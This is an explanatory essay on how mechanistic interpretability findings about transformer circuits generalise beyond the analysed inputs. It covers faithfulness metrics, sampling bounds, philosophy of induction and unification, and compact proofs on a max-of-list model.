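# From a few analysed circuits to all inputs: when a finding in mechanistic interpretability generalises

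## What is claimed when a circuit is said to explain a task

Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of machine-learning research that examines the activity inside a trained neural network to learn how it produces its outputs. Developers design the training procedure, but training sets the network's parameters, and nobody writes down the method those parameters carry out. Researchers try to recover that method, typically by choosing a narrow task, such as picking the right verb form for a subject, running the network on a set of examples, and looking for the internal parts on which the answer depends. They then describe what they found as the way the network does the task.

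To say that a circuit explains a task is to make a claim about more inputs than the examples analysed. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) defines understanding a network partly as the ability to predict its behaviour "even on arbitrary inputs", whereas the analysis starts from a dataset that somebody chose. How much evidence is needed to generalise from that dataset to other inputs depends on exactly what the researchers claim.

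### Transformers, circuits and interventions

Most of this work concerns transformers, the architecture behind current language models. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers that passes through a stack of layers. A standard layer contains several attention heads, which carry information from one position in the text to another, and an MLP (multi-layer perceptron) block, which transforms the vector at each position separately. Heads and blocks add their outputs to the vector, so after any layer it equals the starting vector plus everything the components have added so far, as Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) explain in their survey *Understanding AI from the Inside*. Researchers call this running total the residual stream. At the end, the network converts the vector at the last position into a score, called a logit,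 for every possible next token. Because the contributions are added together, a researcher can alter one of them and see how the logits change.

*Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (Wu, Tonin and Cevher, 2026) uses the example prompt "The book on the table". The next word should be "is", not "are", so information about whether "book" is singular or plural has to reach the last position. A circuit is a subgraph of the network that supposedly does this job. It consists of nodes, usually heads and MLP blocks, and the edges along which information flows between them. For example, a circuit might contain a head that carries the number of the subject forward and an MLP block that raises the logits of singular verbs. The mechanism is the computation that the circuit carries out, here something like "find the subject, identify its number, favour the matching verb". Two circuits with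 no heads in common could carry out the same mechanism.

Researchers test a proposed circuit by interfering with the network while it runs. Ablation removes a component's contribution by putting something uninformative in its place: zeros, the component's average over a dataset, or its value on some other prompt. Activation patching uses a value from a chosen second prompt. Suppose a researcher runs the network on "The books on the table", stores the output of one head, and inserts it into the run on "The book on the table". If the network now favours "are", the head carries something on which the choice of verb depends. (Many researchers stretch the term to cover zeros and noise as well, as Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) point out in *MIB*, a benchmark for interpretability methods.)

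An interchange intervention uses the same operation to test a more specific hypothesis: that an activation represents a particular variable. Suppose the head's output encodes the number of the subject and nothing else relevant. Then inserting its output on "The dogs near the gate" into the run about the book should produce "are", and inserting its output on "The dog near the gates" should leave "is" in place. If the second insertion produces "are", the head probably encodes the number of the nearest noun.

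The choice of replacement value changes what the circuit explains. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, note that averages and values from other prompts delete only the information that varies across the dataset, while zeros also delete what is constant. They illustrate this with a tiny transformer, compiled from a known program, that computes what proportion of the characters so far are x's. The network uses one of its connections only for the positions of the tokens, which are the same for every input. The connection therefore belongs in the circuit if its value is replaced with zeros but not if it is replaced with a value from another input, and both answers are correct for the same network and prompts. In the verb example, both prompts call for a verb, so patching between them leaves untouched whatever makes the network produce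 a verb at all. The resulting circuit explains only the choice between "is" and "are".

### Faithfulness and its averages

The standard score for a circuit is its faithfulness, meaning how much of the network's behaviour remains when researchers ablate everything outside the circuit. Mueller and colleagues write it as

f = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(M) − m(∅))

where m measures the behaviour, M is the full network, C is the network with only the circuit intact, and ∅ is the network with every component ablated. Let m be the logit of "is" minus the logit of "are". If the full network scores 3, the fully ablated one −2, and the circuit 2, then f = (2 + 2) / (3 + 2) = 0.8. A score of 1 means that the circuit reproduces the full network's margin, and 0 means that it recovers nothing. The score can also fall below 0 or rise above 1, since a circuit may favour the wrong verb more strongly than the ablated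 network does, or the right one more strongly than the full network does.

Researchers report faithfulness over a dataset. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026), for instance, divides the average numerator by the average denominator. Suppose the full network scores 3 on each of four prompts and the fully ablated network scores −2 on each. If the circuit scores 7, 5, 2 and −2, its average is 3, so its faithfulness is 1 even though it picks the wrong verb on the fourth prompt.

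Miller and colleagues re-examined a circuit in GPT-2, a small language model from 2019. The circuit is meant to explain indirect object identification, the task of naming the right person at the end of a sentence. It matched the network on average but not on many individual prompts, and a few scores were in the tens of thousands of per cent. They recommend reporting the worst case alongside the average.

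Wu and colleagues think the extreme scores are mostly harmless. When the full network barely prefers one verb to the other, the denominator is close to zero, and dividing by it inflates a small discrepancy. In GPT-2 small and another small model, Pythia-160M, the prompts with the worst scores tended to be those where the full network's preference was weak, and the raw gap between circuit and network tended to be smaller on those prompts. This explanation seems right for the outliers, but it doesn't cover the fourth prompt above, where the network has a clear preference and the circuit reverses it. The two situations can't be distinguished from the ratio alone.

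Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, measured how often a circuit gives the same answer as the full network on prompts that were not used to select the circuit. On most tasks, they also counted agreement on the network's mistakes. They then compared pairs of circuits of equal size found by the same automated method. For four such methods, on four language tasks, a common faithfulness score ranked the circuit with lower agreement as better in 13.2% to 24.4% of pairs. They argue that this happens partly because ablation gives the remaining components inputs they would not normally receive, so a circuit can score well by coping with those inputs. When they restored some of the original signals in 100 selected pairs where the score's ranking conflicted with agreement, the ranking reversed in 96. However, the agreement measure also comes from an ablated network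 and does not observe the mechanism directly, so a conflict between the two measures does not prove the faithfulness score wrong.

Faithfulness shows how much performance a circuit supports by itself, but not how much the intact network depends on it, because components elsewhere may compensate when the circuit is gone, as *Slaying the Hydra* (2026) notes. To test for dependence, researchers instead ablate the circuit and leave everything else running.

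### The form of a general claim

With these tools in hand, one can write out what "this circuit explains the task" would mean as a general mechanistic claim:

For every input x in domain D, the network computes behaviour B by mechanism H, to within tolerance ε.

Part of the claim concerns outputs. If B_M(x) is the network's behaviour on x and B_H(x) is what the mechanism would produce, the distance between them must be at most ε for every x in D. A faithfulness score is an average over a sample from D, so using it to support this requirement means generalising from the sample to the whole domain and from the average to each member. Matching outputs would still not be enough, since a long table of memorised answers could produce them too. "By mechanism H" also means that the network's intermediate steps correspond to the steps of H, which interchange interventions test. Researchers may support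 the claim by accumulating successful examples or by testing the predictions of a single account, but either way the evidence they need depends on how they fill in the four blanks.

The domain makes the largest difference. "All inputs" may mean every prompt from one template, such as "The [noun] on the [noun]". With a hundred nouns in each slot, that is 10,000 prompts, few enough to test them all. It may also mean every instance of a task, which can be listed for some tasks but not others. For their arithmetic task, Mueller and colleagues enumerate all pairs of one-digit and two-digit numbers and generate about 75,000 addition and subtraction questions, using six wordings. Nobody can list every English sentence in which a verb has to agree with a subject. Finally, "all inputs" may mean all text. A claim about a head then has to cover computer code, poetry and shopping lists, where the head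 may be doing something unrelated to verbs.

It is risky to assume that a circuit found on one template explains the whole task. Wu and colleagues extracted a separate circuit for each of 1,000 agreement prompts in GPT-2 small. The prompts' templates fell into two groups, and circuits shared many edges within a group but almost none across groups. Since a task can be phrased in endlessly many ways, they conclude that a comprehensive circuit for a task may be out of reach. This is a reasonable concern about circuits, but it is less clear whether it applies to mechanisms, because comparing edges cannot show whether two sets of edges compute the same thing in the same way.

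A claim that a circuit explains a task has to specify its level of description. A researcher may claim that particular edges perform the task, that the network contains a head with a certain role, or only that the network follows a certain algorithm. Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, argue that no single level is the truly mechanistic one, just as a biologist can explain the same organism through its organs or its cells, and that the choice should depend on the purpose of the explanation. Evidence at one level can be nearly useless at another. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) defines a situation in which two circuits with little overlap both preserve a network's performance on the same task. A high score for one set of edges then cannot establish that it is the only circuit for the task, though both sets may still fit the same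 algorithm. A claim about edges therefore needs edge-by-edge ablation and a search for rival circuits, while a claim about an algorithm needs interchange interventions on its variables, repeated wherever the edges change.

The behaviour to be explained may be the network's correct answers, the margin between two candidate words, or its full set of probabilities. In the tests by Mueller and colleagues, GPT-2 small names the right person in 92% of sentences. An explanation of how it succeeds can leave out the other 8%, but an explanation of everything it does has to predict those errors. A head that pushes the output towards the wrong name belongs only in the second explanation. Mueller and colleagues therefore split faithfulness into two summary scores, one that rewards helpful components and one that penalises any departure from the full network.

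Claims also differ in their tolerance for error. A claim may allow a small error on average, a small error on every input, or complete failure on some fraction of inputs, and an average score supports only the first. Current circuits are loose by any of these standards. Barez and colleagues estimate that a circuit typically explains 60% to 80% of behavioural variance. They also propose measuring behavioural coverage, the proportion of inputs on which interfering with the chosen components changes the output by more than a set threshold. This is useful, but a single proportion doesn't show which inputs are left out. If a mechanism fails on 1% of agreement prompts, and these are all the prompts with two nouns joined by "and", then the claimed domain was too wide.

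### Other inputs and other networks

Whether a mechanism holds on all inputs to one network is a separate question from whether it exists in other networks. A mechanism may hold on every input to one network and be missing from a second that differs only in its random starting parameters. Trott (2025), in *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, proposes five axes along which a finding might carry over from one network to another. Components in two networks may do the same job (functional), emerge at a similar point in training (developmental), sit at a similar depth (positional), interact with other components in similar ways (relational), or correspond to similar regions or structures among the network's weights (configurational). Trott applied the developmental and positional axes to attention heads that attend to the immediately preceding token,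 using nine random seeds for each of four sizes of Pythia, a family of openly available models. These heads emerged after roughly 1,000 training steps in almost all of the models, but their positions varied much more. The study measured attention patterns, which is necessary but, as Trott says, not sufficient for establishing what the heads do.

The inputs that matter to someone using an explanation are usually the ones nobody has examined. Sharkey and colleagues list among the field's aims monitoring AI systems for signs of dangerous cognition and predicting how models will act in unseen situations. An auditor who already has the network's output on a prompt does not need a circuit to predict it, so the circuit is useful mainly for prompts that nobody has run. On those prompts, a claim that holds for one template can mislead someone who takes it for a claim about the task. Wu and colleagues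 give a small example. They obtained a circuit from one sentence to encourage plural verbs, then patched it while the network processed another sentence, and the network shifted towards singular verbs instead.

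## Counting instances and testing a unifying hypothesis

Researchers have to base claims about untested prompts on results from tested ones. One way is enumerative induction, which infers that all cases have a property because every examined case has it. For example, a researcher might run 1,000 agreement prompts, find that the circuit matches the network on each, and conclude that it matches on every agreement prompt. Alternatively, the researcher can propose a unifying hypothesis, a single account of the computation from which the results on many different inputs follow, and look for a result that contradicts it. Both approaches use ablation and patching, but a researcher counting instances tests more random prompts, while one testing a unifying hypothesis looks for the prompt on which it is most likely to fail.

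### What a run of successes supports

Suppose a researcher draws n inputs at random from the domain and tests the proposed mechanism on each. An input passes if the mechanism reproduces the network's output and its intermediate steps to within the stated tolerance. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, call agreement on the steps explanatory faithfulness, to distinguish it from behavioural faithfulness, which concerns outputs alone. If the mechanism fails on a proportion q of the domain, the probability that all n inputs pass is (1 − q)^n. The usual 95% upper bound is the value of q at which this probability falls to 0.05:

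q = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

For three inputs the bound is 63%, for ten it is 26%, and for 1,000 it is 0.3%. So a mechanism that is wrong on 63% of the domain would still pass three random tests one time in twenty. For large n the bound is close to 3/n, which means that making it ten times tighter takes ten times as many inputs. (In a small domain sampled without repeats, it is slightly tighter.)

The test has to include the internal steps, because different mechanisms can produce the same outputs. In *Same behavior, different mechanism*, He, Wu and colleagues (2026) built two small networks that have the same output probabilities for every input. The units feed back into each other in one network and pass the signal along a chain in the other. Trials that set the input and read only the output can never distinguish them. Recording a single internal unit gives odds of 20 to 1 in favour of the right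 network after about 17 trials.

Their general result concerns which claims a finite experiment can establish. It depends on an information distance, D*, which is the average evidence per trial, under the best experimental design, against the most similar mechanism for which the claim is false. If D* is zero, no number of trials can certify the claim. If it is positive, certifying the claim with error probability α takes at least log(1/α)/D* trials on average. If the claim is that a mechanism's failure rate is below q, the mechanism in fact never fails, and the trials are random pass-or-fail tests, then D* is −log(1 − q). The formula then gives the same sample sizes as the bound above, about 1,000 trials for q = 0.3%. Random testing can never certify that the failure rate is exactly zero in a domain too large to list, because some possible mechanisms have failure rates arbitrarily close to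 zero, which makes D* zero. He and colleagues certify weaker claims, for instance that some small set of attention heads carries the answer in more than 95% of prompt pairs.

The bound also applies only to the distribution the researcher sampled. If all 1,000 agreement prompts come from one template, then 0.3% bounds the failure rate only on that template, not on the rest of English. Even a very large sample from one of Wu, Tonin and Cevher's two groups of templates would not have revealed the other.

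### The probability that there are no exceptions

An upper bound on the failure rate is not a probability that the mechanism holds on every input. To get that probability, one needs a prior, meaning a distribution of belief over the possible failure rates before testing. Suppose that every rate from 0 to 1 is equally likely beforehand. Averaging (1 − q)^n over all values of q gives 1/(n + 1) as the probability that n inputs pass, and likewise 1/(N + 1) as the probability that all N inputs in the domain pass. Dividing the second expression by the first gives

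P(all N pass | n have passed) = (n + 1)/(N + 1)

This is related to Laplace's rule of succession, which says that after n passes and no failures, the next input passes with probability (n + 1)/(n + 2). Consider a network that does arithmetic on pairs of numbers from 0 to 96, of which there are 97 × 97 = 9,409. After 1,000 pairs have passed, the next pair will pass with probability 99.9%, but the probability that all 9,409 pass is only 10.6%. With numbers from 0 to 112, there are 12,769 pairs, and the probability that all of them pass drops to 7.8%. In an infinite domain, that probability is zero after any finite number of passes.

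Most people would be more confident than this after 1,000 successes and no failures. They can defend that confidence by treating "no exceptions" as a serious possibility from the start. Suppose they give the general law, a failure rate of exactly zero, a prior probability of 0.1, and spread the other 0.9 evenly over rates from 0 to 1. Then

P(law | n have passed) = 0.1 / (0.1 + 0.9/(n + 1))

which is 55% after ten passes and 99% after 1,000.

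| Random inputs, all passing | 95% upper bound on failure rate | Probability that all 9,409 pass, uniform prior | Probability of the law, prior of 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 63% | 0.04% | 31% |
| 10 | 26% | 0.1% | 55% |
| 100 | 3% | 1.1% | 92% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 10.6% | 99% |

In both calculations, 1,000 passes multiply the odds on "no exceptions" by roughly a thousand, but the starting odds differ. A uniform prior makes every number of failing pairs from 0 to 9,409 equally likely, so "no exceptions" starts with a probability of 1 in 9,410 and is still unlikely after its odds rise a thousandfold. If it starts at 1 in 10, the same increase makes it nearly certain. The researcher therefore needs a reason for starting at 1 in 10, and it can't be the 1,000 passes, because the calculation already uses them.

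Even the 99% depends on choosing rivals that are easy to eliminate. Most failure rates between 0 and 1 are large, and a handful of tests rules them out. If the only serious rival is instead a mechanism that works except on 0.1% of inputs, it would pass 1,000 random tests with probability 37%, and the probability of a law with a prior of 0.1 would rise only to 23%. This second choice of rivals seems closer to the real situation, because someone generalising about a circuit should worry about networks that handle a few inputs by a separate route.

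### One thousand arithmetic problems

Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2026) make an inference of this kind in *Grokking*. They trained a 48-layer transformer on addition, subtraction, multiplication and division modulo 97, where counting returns to 0 after 96. They were studying grokking, in which a network gets its training examples right early, performs near chance on unseen examples for a long time, and then abruptly starts getting those right too.

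The researchers located the attention heads responsible by patching between pairs of problems and measuring how far the logits moved from the first problem's answer towards the second's. To check that the result didn't depend on particular numbers, they restored the identified circuit on 1,000 randomly sampled problems and measured how much this favoured the correct answer. The distribution of effects lay clearly above zero, while that for random controls centred on zero. They conclude that the mechanism is "a general algorithm applied to all inputs" rather than a memorised lookup for some of them.

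If all 1,000 problems had passed a test chosen in advance, we could say with 95% confidence that the failure rate was below 0.3%, or about 28 of the 9,409 pairs. But Zhang and colleagues report only a shifted distribution and don't say on how many problems the effect was absent or reversed, so we can't apply this bound. The shift does show that the chosen heads carry something that usually helps the correct answer, and that patching arbitrary parts of the network doesn't have the same effect. However, a distribution can shift a long way while a minority of problems stays below zero, and a positive effect may still be too small for the model to choose the correct answer.

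The measure also does not separate an algorithm from a lookup table. Restoring the heads would raise the correct logit even if they only retrieved stored answers. The network trained on half of the pairs, so if the 1,000 problems came from all the pairs, it could have memorised the answers to about 500. The network also learned to answer the held-out pairs, which is better evidence against memorisation. The paper also reports that, during training, the vectors representing the 97 numbers came to form a ring, which matches the way the numbers wrap around. Every problem uses those vectors, so this finding is relevant to all 9,409 pairs, although it does not establish what the later layers do with the ring.

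The researchers had already listed every pair in this domain to divide them into training and test sets. They could therefore have repeated the patching test on all of them, with no need to infer anything from a sample.

### Why one instance sometimes suffices

In *A System of Logic* (1843), John Stuart Mill asked why one instance is sometimes enough for a general conclusion, while in other cases a vast number of instances with no known exception establishes very little. A chemist who determines a property of a newly discovered substance from one good sample expects it to hold for every sample, but centuries of seeing only black crows do not justify the same confidence that all crows are black.

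Before the experiment, the chemist may not know the substance's melting point but has good reason to think that all samples share it, so one measurement is enough to find it. John Norton, in *A Material Theory of Induction* (2003), builds a general view on this kind of case. We may infer the melting point of all bismuth from that of some samples, because bismuth is an element and samples of an element generally agree in such properties. The same inference about wax fails, because "wax" covers many different mixtures. According to Norton, facts about the particular subject matter justify each good induction, and no universal rule takes us from "some As are B" to "all As are B".

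One fact that could do this for neural networks is that the same weights process every input. This is useful but weaker than the fact about elements, because the same weights can carry out quite different computations. Attention heads attend to different things on different inputs, and neurons that are active for one prompt are inactive for another. In a small enough network, a researcher can calculate from the weights how a head will respond to each possible token, including tokens that never appeared in an experiment. This gives them a stronger local fact of Norton's kind. Such calculations are also the starting point for compact proofs, which use an explanation to derive a lower bound on a network's accuracy.

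Nelson Goodman raised a different difficulty in *Fact, Fiction, and Forecast* (1955), which is that the same instances support incompatible generalisations. Call something "grue" if it is green and was examined before a certain date, or if it is blue and was not. Every emerald examined before that date is both green and grue. We still expect emeralds first examined later to be green, so we project "green" but not "grue" from examined cases to others. Goodman's explanation was that "green" is entrenched, meaning that people have often used it in successful predictions.

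The same problem arises for a circuit. The network might add by a general method, or it might do so only on the examined pairs and look up the answer on all others. Every result so far fits both hypotheses. Random sampling helps within the sampled domain. Training fixed the network's exceptions before the researcher drew the sample, so they can't depend on which inputs were left out, and if there are many, some will probably turn up. But sampling doesn't help outside that domain. A sample of sentences from one template fits the hypothesis that the network uses the circuit on sentences in general and the hypothesis that it uses the circuit only on sentences from that template equally well.

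Enumerative induction seems to depend on more than the number of instances. In *The Inference to the Best Explanation* (1965), Gilbert Harman argued that when it is sound, it is a special case of inferring the best explanation of the evidence. We may conclude that all As are B when that would best explain why the observed As were B, but not when, say, a biased method of selection would explain it just as well. On this view, the value of a new instance depends on which explanations it tests. Suppose a circuit matches the network on 1,000 prompts. The circuit may carry out the network's method for the whole task, but it may also match because every prompt put the subject in the second position, or because the remaining components adapted to the ablation. Another thousand prompts of the same form would not help us choose between these explanations, whereas a single prompt with the subject in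 the fourth position could rule one out.

### What a unifying hypothesis does

Michael Friedman, in *Explanation and Scientific Understanding* (1974), held that an explanation improves our understanding by reducing the number of things we have to accept independently. The kinetic theory of gases, for instance, replaces separate regularities about pressure, temperature and diffusion with facts about moving molecules. Philip Kitcher, in *Explanatory Unification* (1981), focused on the number of argument patterns instead of the number of facts. He proposed that a theory unifies phenomena if it derives many conclusions by using a few patterns repeatedly. He also required the patterns to be stringent, so that one can't fill them in with just anything. Without that requirement, "God wants p to be the case, and what God wants happens, so p" would count as unifying, because it derives every truth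 by a single pattern.

A hypothesis about circuits needs to be stringent enough that a test could refute it. "Some heads move the relevant information to the last position, where later layers use it" fits almost any behaviour of a transformer. "This head copies the grammatical number of the subject, and this block raises the logits of verbs with that number" can fail, because it predicts that changing the number of another noun will not affect the verb, and that patching in a plural subject will change the verb through that block.

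Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) recommend this kind of test in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*. They say the field still lacks a general logic for moving from experimental results to mechanistic claims. They propose that researchers state what operation a component performs, then derive where and when an intervention should have effects, which later quantities should change, and which should stay roughly the same. They give an example from neuroscience. Before a mouse makes a planned movement, activity in a motor region on each side of its brain predicts the movement. Each side might sustain this activity alone, both might sustain it redundantly, or each might depend on the other. When experimenters briefly silenced one side, its activity was displaced but quickly recovered. When they silenced both, the activity did not recover by the end of the delay before the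 movement. The two results together, unlike repeats of the first, supported the hypothesis that the sides are partly redundant, so that either can sustain the activity and restore it in the other.

Hu and colleagues also suggest repeating the analysis under changed conditions to see what stays the same, because an explanation may be unstable at the level of components but stable at a higher level. For example, a model may use different edges for two templates but carry out the same algorithm.

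A unifying account is most useful where nobody would have thought to test the right inputs. CLIP is a model trained to match images with text. If someone attaches a label reading "phone" to an apple, CLIP may classify the apple as a phone. Kästner and Crook (2024) argue in *Explaining AI through mechanistic interpretability* that nobody could have foreseen this from ordinary reliability testing, but that it became easy to explain and predict once researchers had found neurons that respond both to images of a thing and to its written name. They also argue that applying explanation methods separately in one context after another does not yield generalisable claims about a system, and that researchers need to investigate in a coordinated way how its parts work together. The CLIP case partly supports them. The neurons help explain a class of failures, including failures on pictures that nobody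 has taken, but they don't show which of those pictures CLIP will misclassify.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi explain the difference using an oracle. If an oracle has usually been right, we have a reason to believe its next prediction, whatever that prediction is about. Knowing how the prediction was produced gives us a reason that depends on its content. A researcher who relies on a count of successful prompts treats the circuit as an oracle with a good record, despite having an account of how it works.

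### Measuring how closely results hang together

Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *Evaluating Explanations*, turn several ideas from the philosophy of science into formulas, which they call the Explanatory Virtues Framework. Let E be an explanation and x₁, …, xₙ a set of observations, for example the results of n patching experiments. They define

co-explanation(E) = log [ P(x₁, …, xₙ | E) / (P(x₁ | E) × … × P(xₙ | E)) ]

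The numerator is the probability of all the results together, given E, and the denominator is what that probability would be if the results were independent given E. Co-explanation is therefore high when E makes the actual results more likely to occur together than they would be if they were independent. Unification is the expected value of the same quantity over the results that might have occurred, so one can calculate it before running any experiments.

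Suppose that, according to E, one mechanism handles five different inputs, and it is either the proposed mechanism or some other, with probability 1/2 each. Tests on the five inputs then all pass or all fail, so one result is enough to know the other four, just as one measurement is enough to know the melting point of every sample of a substance. The probability of five passes is 1/2, and the product of the separate probabilities is (1/2)⁵ = 1/32. The ratio is 16, and its logarithm to base 2 is 4, so co-explanation is 4 bits. Five failures also give 4 bits, and no other outcome is possible, so unification is 4 bits too. If the tests were instead independent under E, each passing with probability 1/2, the joint probability would also be 1/32, the ratio would be 1, and unification would be 0 bits.

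Oddly, the formula gives a fully worked-out mechanism a unification of zero. If E predicts the network's exact output on each input with probability 1, the numerator and denominator are both 1. A complete algorithm for addition therefore gets the same score as a table that lists all 9,409 answers separately. The score is above zero only when E links results that it leaves uncertain. This makes the formula suitable for the early stage of an investigation, when researchers suspect a common mechanism without knowing what it is, but it can't by itself distinguish a general algorithm from a list.

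A different virtue in the framework can. An explanation is hard to vary if no small edit would improve the quantity

hv(E) = log P(x | E) − k(E)

where x is the data already collected and k(E) is the complexity of the explanation, for instance the number of bits needed to write it down. Suppose E is "the network outputs a + b modulo 97", and somebody adds "except on the pair (3, 5), where it outputs 40". It takes about 13 bits to pick out one pair among 9,409 and about 7 to specify one answer among 97. If nobody has tested that pair, the exception costs some 20 bits and improves the fit to the data by nothing, so deleting it is an improvement. If somebody has tested it and the network really does output 40, the exception may be worth its cost.

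This is a reasonable way to penalise grue-like hypotheses, but it only moves Goodman's problem to the choice of language, because the length of a description depends on the language used. A language with a short word for "grue" could need a long definition for "green". Ayonrinde and Jaburi accept that interpretability has no settled measure of simplicity and consider finding one a priority, partly because researchers have published incompatible accounts of the same network that all seemed valid.

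Ayonrinde and Jaburi assess current methods and find that circuit explanations do well on falsifiability but poorly on unification and co-explanation. Researchers mostly study one circuit at a time, and they don't usually prefer explanations in which circuits for related tasks share parts. At the extreme, a complete record of the network's arithmetic on each input is perfectly accurate and covers any domain, but it treats every input separately and compresses nothing. Their framework also includes fruitfulness, which is success on data that nobody had when they formed the explanation. They compare this to a test set in machine learning, and they allow the new data to be either more of the same kind or observations sought out to break the explanation. Only the second kind would show that the researcher had drawn the domain too widely.

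### Does unification support a claim, or assume it?

A unified account is more satisfying than a list, but that doesn't settle whether it is more likely to be true. In *A Bayesian Account of the Virtue of Unification* (2003), Wayne Myrvold argued that unification and probable truth are directly connected. He measured how well a hypothesis unifies two pieces of evidence by how much more informative it makes one about the other, which is close to the formula above. He then showed that, on a logarithmic scale, the support the two pieces jointly give the hypothesis is the sum of the support each gives separately and the degree to which the hypothesis unifies them.

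With five tests, all of the support can come from this last term. Let H be the hypothesis that one mechanism handles all five inputs, and let the rival hypothesis be that each input has its own mechanism. Each test passes with probability 1/2 under either hypothesis, so a single pass favours neither. Five passes have probability 1/2 under H and 1/32 under the rival, which multiplies the odds on H by 16. If the probability of H was 10% before the tests, it is now 64%. The tests could also have refuted H, for example if four had passed and one had failed.

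So unification can raise a hypothesis's probability. But consider a sixth input that nobody has examined. H is a claim about the whole domain, so it implies that this input will pass if the other five did. Let H* be the hypothesis that the five examined inputs share a mechanism and the sixth uses another. The first five tests have the same probabilities under H* as under H, so five passes also multiply the odds of H* against the rival by 16, and the relative odds of H and H* don't change. The passes are evidence against a patchwork of mechanisms among the examined inputs, but they don't favour H over a hypothesis that limits the shared mechanism to those inputs.

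Marc Lange's *Bayesianism and Unification* (2004) argues that unification in Myrvold's sense is both too easy and too difficult to achieve, and that the measure misses what makes unification count in a theory's favour. Circuits can illustrate both complaints. The hypothesis that a bug in the evaluation code makes all five tests pass or all five fail would score the full 4 bits without identifying anything common in the network, while the complete algorithm for addition scores zero. Correlation between results is therefore neither sufficient nor necessary for them to have a common source in the network, which is what a researcher wants. An interchange intervention is better evidence of a common source than another correlated success, because it changes the supposed source and checks whether the outputs change with it.

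### Inputs that nobody has examined

Choosing between H and H* seems to require a test on the sixth input, after which the researcher no longer needs to extrapolate. Daniel Steel named this problem the extrapolator's circle in *Across the Boundaries* (2008), a book on extrapolation in biology and the social sciences. For example, toxicologists want to infer from animal studies whether a substance causes cancer in people. The inference is sound if the relevant mechanism is the same in both. But if the only way to find that out were to study the whole mechanism in people, the animal studies would be unnecessary.

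Steel's solution is to compare the mechanisms only at the stages where they are likely to differ, preferably late ones, since an earlier difference that matters should also affect later stages. For example, the mould toxin aflatoxin causes liver cancer in rats, while mice are largely resistant. Researchers can compare how rats, mice and people metabolise it to decide which animal is the better guide to its effects in people, without first establishing how often it causes cancer in people.

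The analogous procedure for a network is to check one or two intermediate quantities on a new prompt instead of repeating the whole analysis. If the proposed mechanism extracts the subject's grammatical number and passes it to a particular block, the researcher can check whether the expected head attends to the subject and whether its output encodes the right number. This is much easier than in biology, because running the network once makes every internal value available. An automated monitor could check each prompt as it arrives. The researcher would still be examining the new input, but far less thoroughly than the original ones, and the circle arises only if everything has to be examined.

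However, the method detects only differences that show up at the chosen checkpoints. The head the researcher is watching may carry the expected signal while information that took another route determines the answer. Hu and colleagues also point out that how much other components compensate for an ablated head varies between inputs. The check works only with evidence that there is no other route, which is again a claim about all inputs. Sometimes the weights can provide that evidence. Otherwise the researcher has to look for inputs on which another route is most likely, such as sentences with an intervening noun, and intervene on those.

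A similar circularity arises between networks. Trott asks on what basis someone who has found a circuit in GPT-2 could expect to find it in other models. *A Toy Model of Universality (2023)*, which concerns networks trained on operations from group theory, reports that the researchers observed all the different mechanisms behind one behaviour only after studying many more networks. The paper therefore recommends checking findings in many models. Likewise, although no sample of inputs can prove that there is only one mechanism, a broad sample is a good way to discover that there are several.

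Aljaafari, Carvalho and Freitas (2026), in *From Circuit Evidence to Mechanistic Theory*, try to combine the two standards by inferring general descriptions from a collection of circuits. They argue that circuits remain isolated results, with no shared way to tell when two findings are evidence for the same mechanism. They describe each circuit at two levels. A "causal functional signature" records what its components do, based on causal attribution and the roles of the tokens involved. An architectural signature describes how the circuit is put together, in terms that do not depend on model size.

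The architectural signatures come from inductive logic programming, which searches for logical rules that cover the positive examples and exclude the negative ones. In an invented example, the program receives several circuits for copying and several for other tasks, and finds the rule "a head attends to an earlier token, and a later head reads its output". We can compare such rules by θ-subsumption. Roughly, one rule subsumes another if, after suitable substitutions for its variables, all its conditions appear among the other's. The rule "some head attends to an earlier token" subsumes the rule above and is more general. This gives a definite meaning to the question of whether two circuits are instances of the same thing.

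Aljaafari and colleagues report that the functional signatures separate different strategies, such as copying by attention heads and binding of information by MLP blocks. The learned rules distinguish circuits by structure considerably better than standard methods for comparing graphs or lists of features, and they support transfer to models of other sizes and architectures. The proposal is enumerative in that it starts from a collection of instances, but it produces a rule that, unlike a count of successes, a new circuit can contradict.

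The instances in this collection are circuits, though, not inputs. A rule learned from twenty circuits gives researchers reason to expect a certain structure in the twenty-first. But if they found each circuit by averaging over prompts from a single template, the rule summarises twenty averages, and a mechanism that appears only in other sentences will be missing from all of them. To learn whether the structure produces the behaviour on a new kind of sentence, researchers still have to intervene on such a sentence, or show from the weights that the result could not have been different.

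## Finding the largest number in a list: a proof that covers every input

If the task and the network are simple enough, researchers can prove something about the network's behaviour on every input without running it on each one. *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) introduced this method with small transformers trained to output the largest number in a list. In the main experiment, an input is a list of four whole numbers from 0 to 63, so there are 64⁴ = 16,777,216 possible inputs. Each network has one layer with a single attention head and no MLP block. Gross and colleagues trained 151 networks from different random seeds, each on 384,000 random lists, less than 2.5% of the possible inputs. On average, the networks answered 99.92% of all lists correctly.

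### Attend to the largest number, then copy it

The network gives its answer at the last position in the list. The head scores each of the four numbers, exponentiates the scores, and divides each exponential by the sum of all four, which gives attention weights that add up to 1. Each number then changes the logits in proportion to its weight.

Gross and colleagues multiplied the network's weight matrices to get two tables. The first gives each number's attention score for each possible last number in the list. The score rises by about 1.24 each time the number increases by one, almost regardless of the last number. Since e^1.24 is about 3.4, the number 50 gets 3.4 times as much attention as 49 and about 140 times as much as 46. The second table shows how attending to a number changes each logit. Attending to a number raises its own logit more than any other, except for numbers below about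 7. This exception matters little because only 7⁴ = 2,401 lists consist entirely of numbers from 0 to 6.

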